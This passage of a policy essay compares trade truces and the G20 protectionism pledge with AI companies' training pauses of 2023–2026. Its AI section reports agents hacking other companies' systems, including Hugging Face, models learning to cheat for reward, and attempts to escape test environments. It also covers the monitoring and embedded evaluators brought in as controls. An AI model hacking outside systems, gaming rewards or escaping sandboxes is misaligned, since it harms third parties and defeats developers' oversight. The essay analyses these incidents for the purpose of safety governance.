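The 20% ceiling equals the rate under the Busan truce, which combined a 10% fentanyl tariff with a 10% reciprocal tariff. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said overall rates would stay within the levels in earlier deals and that the change would "top up a few percentage points", according to Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026). The tariffs from 2018 would still apply on top of the 20%, so a product already subject to a 25% duty could be taxed at 45%.

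China called the investigation unilateral and a violation of WTO rules, and reserved the right to respond. In August, its commerce ministry had already described excess capacity as a pretext for tariffs (China Daily, *China opposes possible US tariffs over so-called 'overcapacity'*, 2026). *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries' leaders* (Ma, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw the investigation as an attempt to rebuild US bargaining power after the court ruling and Republican losses in the midterm elections.

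Greer has the stronger argument if the truce was a promise about tariff levels, as China itself described it in May, but China is right to object if it was a promise not to take new measures. USTR also called 20% an "agreement rate" that could increase depending on the negotiations, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026), so the proposal is a threat of higher tariffs as well as a replacement for earlier ones.

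China has not treated the new tariffs as the end of the truce. At the briefing where he criticised them, the commerce ministry's spokesman said that extending the truce again would serve both countries (Huang and Xie, 2026, *商务部：坚决反对美对中国等经济体加征301关税*).

### Why neither side has walked away

Both governments can quickly do each other serious damage. American manufacturers cannot easily replace Chinese rare earths, and Chinese companies still want American chips, software and aircraft parts. Both countries also have influential exporters who depend on the other's market. In Fearon's model, these conditions lower the payoff from open rivalry and make restraint worthwhile even when cheating is tempting. Weisel similarly thinks that both governments consider the alternatives far worse than an uneasy truce.

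This kind of leverage works without a court or an inspector. In 2025 China's rare-earth controls brought the United States back to negotiations within weeks, and American restrictions on software and ethane gave China a reason to issue licences. But a threat can provoke a counter-threat, as it did that October. Leverage works best when the other side knows what it must do to have the measure lifted.

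Each side also has an incentive to hold something back as leverage. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its promises all at once. If it bought every promised cargo in the spring, it would have less to withhold when Washington introduced a new chip rule in the autumn. Weisel suspects that China ordered only 200 Boeing aircraft, fewer than expected, for the same reason. Suspending tariffs instead of repealing them gives the United States similar leverage.

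### Do short renewals help?

Frequent deadlines let each side withhold the next extension if the other cheats. They also let governments address problems that the original text missed, as they did with export controls in London and Busan. Neither side has restored the 24 percentage points of tariffs suspended in Geneva, despite the crisis of October 2025 and the court ruling. So far, renewal has been likely enough to keep the truce from unravelling, as agreements can when both sides know which round is the last.

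The record is much weaker on commitments to act, rather than refrain from acting. Farm purchases still fell short as the November deadline approached, and rare-earth supplies did not return to their earlier level. China did best on soybeans, where it had promised a specific annual quantity. That pledge runs longer than any of the short truce extensions, so clear terms probably mattered more than frequent deadlines.

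Short renewals also impose costs on companies. Suppose a Chinese importer ordered $1 million of American machinery on 10 November for delivery on 19 January, nine days after the truce was due to end. If China restored its 24% tariff, the importer would owe another $240,000. Some companies will cancel such orders, and others will rush goods in before a deadline. Newsroom America reports that the proposed American tariffs could cause such a rush in early 2027. The Lowy Institute expects the continuing uncertainty to hold back trade and investment worldwide.

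Both governments are also preparing for a breakdown. Weisel notes that they see the truce as time to strengthen their competitiveness. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. China has been building up its own chip industry for the same reason. These preparations protect each country if the truce fails, but they also give each government less reason to fear that failure.

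In the earlier example, if preparation raised the payoff of open rivalry from 1 to 2, the time limit for detecting and answering a breach would fall from six months to three. If both sides use a truce to reduce their dependence on each other, they may therefore need to detect and answer breaches faster as the truce goes on.

A longer truce would not remove this incentive, since both countries also prepared during the year-long Busan truce. But it would give companies time to use the lower tariffs and exporters more reason to defend them. The two-month extension gives them little of either. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to discuss another renewal at the G20 summit in Miami in December. USTR will not open hearings on its new tariffs until 25 January, 15 days after the current truce expires, so the leaders may have to renew the truce before either knows the final American tariff rate.

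## Why some trade standstills held and others did not

The four commitments differed in their coverage, their enforcement and how well governments kept them.

| | Uruguay Round | G20 pledge | Duty moratorium | US–China truces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was frozen | Barriers that broke GATT rules, and measures taken to gain bargaining power | New barriers to trade and investment, new export restrictions, and export support that broke WTO rules | Duties on electronic transmissions, at zero | Named tariffs, and since 2025 some export controls and port fees |
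| Visibility of a breach | High, but governments disputed its legality | High for tariffs, low for subsidies | High | High for tariffs, low for slow licensing |
| Monitor | Surveillance Body, with no power to rule | WTO, OECD and UNCTAD, plus Global Trade Alert | WTO General Council, through periodic reviews | The two governments |
| Cost of a breach | Criticism, or a formal dispute if GATT rules were also broken | Criticism | No legal penalty | Retaliation, often within weeks |
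| Exceptions | Measures GATT allowed, if no stricter than necessary | Rescue and stimulus measures, if governments minimised the harm | None, but members disputed the scope | Anything the truce did not name |
| Duration | Over seven and a half years | Ten years | 1998 to 2026, with two gaps | 33 days for Osaka; since May 2025 for the Geneva tariff suspension |
| Result | Many complaints, few measures withdrawn | Few tariff increases, many subsidies | No member charged the duty | Suspended tariffs stayed suspended after Geneva, but purchases fell short |

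No single row explains the results. Breaches were easy to see under both the moratorium and the Uruguay Round standstill, for example, but governments fully kept only the moratorium.

Four cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most. The years after 2008 provide better evidence, because dozens of governments faced the same shock and economists could compare their responses.

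### Binding rules and the G20 pledge

Evenett (2009), in *What Can Be Learned From Crisis-Era Protectionism?*, asked whether WTO rules or the G20 pledge had restrained governments in the first ten months after the Washington summit. He drew his conclusions from patterns in the 428 government measures that Global Trade Alert had investigated by September 2009, without using a statistical model.

As far as Evenett knew, no government had raised a tariff above its bound rate. But most governments' tariffs were far enough below their bound rates that they could legally have matched the Smoot-Hawley increase. Most rich countries and China had much less room, though Evenett thinks they would have chosen bailouts anyway, so the crisis did not really test their tariff limits.

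The financial crisis did test the European Union's strict rules on state aid to companies, and governments scaled those rules back in late 2008. Evenett concludes from this that governments can isolate one rule-breaker, but a large group may reject the rule altogether if confronted. Legal rulings also come too late in a financial crisis. Leaders may have to decide a bank's fate over a weekend, while a WTO ruling could take 18 months.

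According to *Jaw Jaw not War War* (Evenett and Fritz, 2019), governments remained reluctant after the crisis to complain about each other's breaches because they had committed breaches themselves. In the WTO's first five years, its members brought one dispute for every $85 billion of trade between G20 countries. By 2019, the figure had risen to more than $500 billion per dispute.

The G20 pledge was also weak because the leaders who made it did not control many of the decisions it covered. In many countries an independent agency decides whether to impose anti-dumping duties. Provincial governments can favour local suppliers, and a central bank can rescue domestic banks on terms that hurt foreign ones. A president may have to accept a "buy national" clause to get a stimulus bill through the legislature. Most EU member states were not in the G20. Evenett therefore questions whether many leaders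 could have kept the promise even if they had wanted to.

Some evidence suggests that binding rules did more than he allows. In *Determinants of trade policy responses to the 2008 financial crisis*, Gawande, Hoekman and Cui (2011) studied tariffs in Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that bound rates restrained tariffs even where the overhang was large. They also found that the effect was the same before and after the crisis began. Bound rates may therefore help explain why tariffs were generally low, but they do not explain why governments showed unusual restraint after 2008.

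### How much protection was missing

*Is Protectionism on the Rise?* (Kee, Constantinescu and Nicita, 2013) measured changes in tariffs and anti-dumping duties in about 100 countries between 2008 and 2009. It calculated an average tariff for each country, giving more weight to goods that made up a large share of its imports or whose imports responded strongly to tariffs. Only a few countries, including Russia, Argentina, Turkey and China, raised tariffs on major imports.

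In their VoxEU summary, they estimate that these changes together reduced world imports by at most $43 billion, or 0.4%. World imports fell by 24% in 2009, so the new tariffs and duties account for no more than about 2% of the fall. The G20 countries had generally kept their pledge on tariffs. These figures leave out subsidies and don't explain why tariffs changed so little.

Henn and McDonald (2011), in *Protectionist Responses to the Crisis*, also included subsidies and bailouts. They compared trade between pairs of countries affected by a new measure with trade in the same product between unaffected pairs. Affected trade fell by 5% to 8% relative to unaffected trade. They estimated the total loss at about 0.2% of world trade, or $30–35 billion a year, but excluded a third of the measures because data were incomplete.

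They also found that domestic measures, such as bailouts, did more damage to trade in the affected products than border measures did. This result is less certain than the others because a bailout tends to disadvantage nearly all foreign suppliers of a product, which leaves few unaffected ones for comparison. Among border measures, the less transparent ones tended to do more harm.

All these early totals are probably too low. Using later data, Evenett (2014) found in *The growing threat to global trade* that the turn to protectionism had been stronger than previously thought.

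To judge how much restraint there was, researchers also need an estimate of what governments would normally have done in such a deep recession. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates*, come closest to providing one. They used quarterly data on trade remedies in the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada and South Korea, and worked in three steps:

1. They estimated how these governments had responded to unemployment, exchange rates and their trading partners' growth from 1988 to September 2008. A rise in unemployment one standard deviation larger than usual, for example, went with a 52% increase in the number of products under new investigation in the next quarter.
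2. They fed the actual economic figures from October 2008 to the end of 2010 into this model. It predicted new barriers on up to 15% of American imports other than oil and 14% of European ones. Just before the crisis, barriers of this kind had covered only 2% to 3%.
3. They added the crisis years to the data and estimated the model again, to find out why the predicted surge had not happened.

The gap between the prediction and the outcome is the best available measure of restraint, but the model had to extrapolate from milder recessions. It also covers only trade remedies, so governments may have supplied some of the missing protection by other means, such as subsidies.

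### Supply chains

A tariff on imported steel helps domestic steelmakers but raises costs for a carmaker that exports cars made with it. Gawande and colleagues tested whether such firms had kept tariffs down, using two measures for each sector: the share of its imports that ended up in the country's own exports, and the share of its exports that foreign companies used as inputs for their exports. Those foreign companies also have a reason to lobby for low tariffs, because they want their suppliers' costs to stay low.

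The study found that supply chains were the most powerful economic factor in how the seven countries responded to the crisis. Pressure from domestic exporters mattered most in Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, while foreign buyers had a strong influence in Brazil, India and Turkey.

Evenett objects that supply chains cannot explain bailouts, the most common form of discrimination in his data. They also do not explain a dozen measures that encouraged firms to buy local parts and materials, which would break up supply chains.

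His objection is weaker if supply chains influenced the kind of protection governments chose rather than the amount. Hoekman (2012), in *Trade Policy*, argues that Europe, North America and much of East Asia were so integrated that tariffs no longer helped their industries much. This would explain why the EU and the United States relied on financial support instead. Parts of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were less integrated, so their governments had more reason to use trade barriers.

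### Currencies and other economic tools

A government that can cut interest rates, spend more or let its currency fall has less need for tariffs. In Bown and Crowley's model, a one-standard-deviation rise in a country's exchange rate led to 33% more protection, because a stronger currency makes imports cheaper. The dollar and the euro fell sharply in late 2009 and early 2010, which probably held down new barriers during 2010.

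Falling currencies cannot explain restraint everywhere, though, because when one currency falls, others rise against it. Hoekman notes that Brazil was adding protection while its currency was rising. Evenett also points out that several governments with plenty of room to cut interest rates and increase spending, including Germany, China and the United Kingdom, were among those whose measures harmed foreign firms most.

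### Fear of retaliation

Before 2008, the five governments in Bown and Crowley's study imposed more trade barriers on countries whose economies were weak. One likely reason is that struggling firms export their surplus goods at low prices. During the crisis, these governments instead held back from imposing new barriers on partners whose economies were growing slowly or shrinking.

Davis and Pelc (2017), in *Cooperation in Hard Times*, attribute governments' restraint on tariffs during widespread crises to fear of retaliation. When many countries are in trouble at once, each government faces strong pressure at home to protect its industries. One new tariff could then set off many others, just when every country depends on export markets for its recovery.

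A model by the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, which both studies discuss, leads to the opposite prediction. Trade shrinks in a recession, so countries have less to lose from a trade war and should find restraint harder. In Fearon's terms, the dispute is over whether a deep recession makes open rivalry more or less damaging.

Davis and Pelc tested their theory on trade-remedy investigations from 1996 to 2011, product by product, in 29 economies, counting the EU as one. They gave each country a crisis score from 0 to 6, with a point for each kind of crisis it was suffering, such as a currency collapse or a debt default. They then compared countries in crisis alone with countries in crisis at the same time as others, controlling for imports of each product and for exchange rates.

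Among products that had faced at least one investigation, a severe crisis in one country alone raised the chance of an investigation by about 10 percentage points. If the rest of the world was also in deep crisis, the chance fell slightly below its normal level. In a broader sample, a country in severe crisis was 40% less likely to open an investigation when the rest of the world's crisis score was one standard deviation higher. The pattern was similar for tariff increases of 15% or more in 43 countries whose tariffs were far enough below their legal ceilings to allow such increases.

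This finding may not apply to 2008, because that crisis began in the banks. When the researchers tested each kind of crisis separately, they found that countries suffering a banking crisis became more protectionist when such crises were widespread. The overall effect was also no stronger when they counted only crises in a country's main trading partners. That suggests governments feared a general breakdown of trade at least as much as retaliation by one partner, so the result is weaker evidence for a truce between two rivals.

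### How much restraint the pledge itself caused

None of this research isolates the effect of the G20 pledge. Hoekman points out that nobody monitored trade policy comprehensively before 2008, so we can't tell whether governments became more or less active afterwards. Records of trade remedies do go back decades, but all five economies in Bown and Crowley's study had joined the pledge, which left no outsiders for comparison.

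The best reason to doubt that the pledge was decisive is that Davis and Pelc found the same restraint during shared crises from 1997 to 2007, before the pledge existed. They still think that pledges and public monitoring help by reassuring each government that the others are holding back. They could not measure this directly because such coordination happens largely in informal contacts between leaders.

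Evidence from the period after the pledge ended is also inconclusive. Between December 2018 and mid-April 2019, G20 governments introduced measures affecting more than $1.15 trillion of trade, over $250 billion more than in the same period a year earlier. Evenett and Fritz think that what restraint remained weakened once the G20 dropped the pledge. But governments outside the G20, which had never made the pledge, more than doubled their use of protectionism over the same months, so something else was probably driving the increase in both groups.

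The pledge also did not end the usual link between recessions and protectionism. Central Banking's *ECB paper says global economy still haunted by 'spectre of protectionism'* describes a study by Georgiadis and Gräb, which found that countries still turned to trade restrictions in recessions after 2009.

The pledge may have prevented some tariffs and trade remedies, but there is no reliable estimate of how many, and the number could be close to zero. Governments imposed fewer barriers than Bown and Crowley's model predicted, but that gap is the combined result of weaker currencies, fear of retaliation, supply chains, bailouts and perhaps the pledge. Researchers could better estimate the pledge's effect by comparing trade remedies before and after 2008 in G20 members and in non-members such as Chile, Malaysia and New Zealand.

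### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government suspend a commitment openly, for a limited time and under stated conditions. Without one, a government under heavy pressure will sometimes break its promise, and other governments may then abandon the agreement. With one, the government can instead suspend its commitment on a single product and keep the rest.

Bagwell and Staiger's *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990) puts this argument into a repeated game like the one Fearon used. In their model, a surge in trade makes cheating more tempting, because a country gains more from a tariff when it imports more. If the agreed tariff cannot rise, cooperation may collapse. Allowing a temporary increase reduces the temptation.

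In the earlier example, a country receives 3 a month for keeping a pledge, 5 for undetected cheating and 1 for open rivalry. If the others need six months to detect a breach, it keeps the pledge. But if an import surge raises the payoff from cheating to 7 a month for those six months, cheating becomes worth 38.1 in total, compared with 30 for keeping the pledge, so the country cheats.

An escape clause could change that decision. Suppose the country may openly impose a limited tariff, worth 6.5 a month during the surge, if it gives its partners concessions that cost it 1.5 a month. It then receives 5 a month during the surge and 3 a month afterwards. That is worth 39.4 in total, more than it would get by cheating. In ordinary months the same tariff is worth only 4, or 2.5 after the concessions, so the country has no reason to use the clause.

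The example works only if the concessions are the right size. If the country lost less than 1 a month from them, it would use the clause all the time. If it lost more than about 1.8, it would rather cheat during the surge. Negotiators have to set the concessions within that range without knowing exactly how much pressure each government will face.

Some evidence supports the theory. Bown and Crowley (2013) examined annual data on American anti-dumping and safeguard tariffs from 1997 to 2006 and found patterns consistent with Bagwell and Staiger's model. (Safeguards are temporary limits on a sudden surge in imports.) Davis and Pelc cite research by Kucik and Reinhardt, which found that states were more likely to join agreements, and to make deeper commitments, when the agreements allowed flexibility. Neither finding proves that a particular agreement would have collapsed without an escape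 clause.

The main objection is that governments will abuse the clause. To use a trade remedy, a government must investigate, show that imports have injured an industry and report the measure to the WTO, where other members can challenge it. Even so, trade-remedy duties can stay in place for years. From 1999 to 2002, they covered 20% of American steel imports. Industries and countries that face anti-dumping duties also become more likely to use them themselves.

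Governments make even more use of an exit that requires nothing from them. By the WTO's count, members used just over 150 trade remedies in 2005 and 2006 but raised applied tariffs by 15% or more, within their bound rates, 560 times. Overhang, the gap between applied and bound rates, lets a government raise a tariff without showing injury or offering anything in return. The G20's allowance for bailouts was similarly easy to use.

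The theory therefore supports exceptions that are public, temporary and costly rather than loose wording. It also assumes that the other parties can recover once an exception ends. A temporary tariff on steel meets that condition much more easily than a temporary permission to train a stronger AI model, because the model still exists after the permission expires.

### Conditions the evidence supports

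The trade record gives the following conditions for judging a proposed AI freeze. The evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

- Breaking the promise brings little gain, or hurts influential groups at home. The evidence is strong for tariffs. No WTO member charged the duty on electronic transmissions even when the moratorium lapsed, and supply chains discouraged tariffs after 2008.
- The promise covers the obvious substitutes. There is strong evidence that governments turn to whatever a promise leaves out. There is little evidence that they would keep a broader promise under pressure, since the EU relaxed its state aid rules in 2008.
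- The other parties can retaliate in time, and the retaliation would hurt. The evidence is moderate. Davis and Pelc's results fit this condition, as do the US–China truces since 2025, but retaliation has also led to escalation.
- The others can quickly see a breach. The evidence is moderate that this is necessary, because hidden subsidies flourished under the G20 pledge. The Uruguay Round shows that it is not sufficient.
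- Those who make the promise control those who could break it. The evidence is limited. Evenett's argument about independent agencies and local governments is plausible, but he did not test it statistically.
- Exceptions are open, temporary and costly to use. The support is mainly theoretical, with some evidence from American tariffs.
- The commitment continues unless the parties agree to end it. The evidence is weak, because it comes mostly from one case, the moratorium that lapsed in 2026 although nearly every member wanted to extend it.

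## Pauses promised and taken by AI companies, 2023–2026

AI companies have paused training several times since 2023, but always on their own initiative and usually for only weeks. No competitor promised anything in return, so these pauses lack the mutual commitment of a trade standstill. They are still the best evidence of whether a developer will hold back when it has something to lose by doing so.

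### The 2023 letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable, and governments would impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

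No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so the halt might have changed little for OpenAI. Its competitors had weaker models and could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. In trade policy, this kind of gap between a agreed limit and current practice is called an overhang.

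Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would not have known how to use the extra months, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to allow time to set up regulators and auditors, and that work did not depend on having stronger models.

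### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic could not have the next level's safeguards ready before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment until they were ready. The policy set no start date or fixed length for a pause.

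On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version. GovAI describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what every leading developer does. In the new text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

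Anthropic's new policy still includes a narrower promise. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix to the policy that applies while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. The company must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has lost its lead. A company three months ahead would therefore have to pause for at most three months. Outsiders would also find it hard to check Anthropic's estimate of its own lead.

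The promise did not hold once keeping it became a heavy burden, as happened with the European Union's state aid rules in 2008. But Anthropic's argument is serious. The 2023 policy committed the company to holding back even if its competitors did not, which is the worst result for a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. For example, it promised to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target of 1 January 2027 and records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. Promises to act had the worst record in the US–China truces, so this early result counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic judges its own success, and it can change a goal as long as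 it records the change.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

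The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its only request is for the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI workers' statement does not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with support from a third party.

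The statement therefore contains no baseline, start date or promise. It concerns monitoring, the step that went wrong in the Uruguay Round, where governments promised a standstill and then argued for four months about how to monitor it. Building the monitoring tools first avoids that problem but lets companies continue at full speed while governments work on the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

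### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning after their agents took unauthorised actions. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and earns a reward when it succeeds. It may learn to cheat or take harmful actions if doing so earns the reward. Both companies have named their training environments as one source of the problem.

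The table draws on Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, and cybersecurity tests of those models |
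| For how long | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold on 18 August | Several weeks, with some environments still on hold on 31 August |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Training in lower-risk environments |
| New safeguard | Monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes | Software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety policy. Nolan reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls, so this was a real test of a promise to stop. OpenAI held back its largest run but continued smaller ones, and Altman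 said that it still expected to release new models soon.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced its pause in advance. By the time they announced the pauses, OpenAI had already resumed some of its training and Anthropic had resumed most of its own, so a competitor that wanted to match either pause would have learned of it too late.

Outsiders could not check the pauses. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that some users asked what evidence they would see that OpenAI had met its own security standards. Others suspected that laboratories might start citing safety when a training run was simply going badly, and outsiders would have trouble telling such a pause from a real safety pause.

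Even the companies may not know what their own systems are doing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says the incident caught OpenAI's officials unawares. An AI company could break a promise about how its models behave without noticing, whereas a government usually knows when it has raised a tariff.

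Some evidence suggests that the companies used the time well. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It fixed the faulty environments before using them again. Liu reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which the company estimates will take about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This continuing use of computing power makes it less likely that the August slowdown was only a gesture.

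Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the changes a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thinks the length of a delay matters less than whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Her approach suits a single careful company, but rivals who want to hold each other to a promise need something they can measure, such as a date or an amount of computing power.

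### The September calls and the outside evaluators

Company leaders had begun to call for a slower pace during the summer. In July Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

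Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. He said he had changed his mind since 2023 because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

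His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei's call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Rival companies had also privately discussed creating a joint safety body, according to the International Business Times article *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026).

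Only the first step took effect at once, because Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. The evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and suggests METR, an independent group that tests AI models, for the job.

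Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The WTO's reports on G20 trade measures had a similar weakness, because governments could contest entries about themselves. An evaluator who can read internal messages and training records does not have to rely on the company's own summary.

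Giving evaluators access at Anthropic could cut the time it takes to detect a breach from months to days. But like the Uruguay Round's Surveillance Body, evaluators can describe a breach and cannot make anyone stop. Anthropic could also withdraw their access, although doing so would itself be a warning. If only one company has evaluators, they cannot tell it whether its competitors are holding back.

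By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

### The six-week delay

In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also described a pause on new releases and a 14-day waiting period before using new models in some research.

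The summer pauses had followed accidents. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, had urged companies to act "proactively" next time, and according to Amodei, Anthropic did.

The essay also proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the use of AI to build better AI, and control the pace of development more generally. Amodei still rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that developers can make it safe.

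Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his reasoning that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would erase almost half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have far less effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

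The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress. In the model, computing power and research produce better AI systems, which then speed up further research. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the forecasters simulate many futures under different assumptions and compare when AI reaches a given ability with and without the delay. The median is the middle result, and the individual results vary widely.

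The figure is so small mainly because the forecasters assume that Anthropic delays one pretraining run but continues its other research. Suppose the run would have taken 20 weeks, and researchers use a six-week delay to find a method that needs 20% less computing power. The run then takes 16 weeks and finishes only two weeks late. In the meantime, the company can keep improving its existing models, and its competitors lose no time.

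Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model also predicts what will happen when AI does most AI research, which has not yet happened at any laboratory, so the exact number is very uncertain. The general point that postponing one run matters much less than slowing the research behind it is more convincing. This is the kind of displacement that weakened the G20 pledge, even if Anthropic did not intend it.

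If the delay set Anthropic back by only a few days, as the estimate implies, it was a much smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggests, and weak evidence that the company would accept a larger one. The commercial cost could still be higher, because customers may have to wait the full six weeks for a better product.

Neither view settles whether the delay was worthwhile. The delay will have been useful if six weeks of security work prevents theft of the weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere on almost the same day.

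### Are companies already free to slow down?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, answered calls for a slowdown by saying that companies are already free to slow down. He is right about the law, since no rule requires a company to train models at a particular speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused without asking anyone's permission.

The companies reply that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

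Sacks's reply works well against a company that says it cannot pause at all, but poorly against the case for a long pause. The companies have shown that they can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but not that one of them could withstand the year or two that Amodei wants if the others continued.

Other critics think the companies gain from appearing cautious. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* argues that such statements let them pose as champions of safety without taking much real initiative. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses, both were reportedly preparing to go public. Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

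A coordinated slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. Amodei writes that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies and countries that are behind have good reason to dislike that, as developing countries did in the Uruguay Round.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of trying to stay at the front so that others will copy its safety practices, because this also encourages them to race. Amodei answers that other companies do copy these practices. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. But he also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example without being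 ahead, which makes it harder to justify staying in front.

A promise can be useful even when it serves the interests of whoever makes it. The WTO's moratorium on digital duties lasted for years largely because governments had little to gain from breaking it. But when a company pauses for its own reasons, its rivals learn little about what it would do if pausing went against its interests.

### How the pauses compare with trade promises

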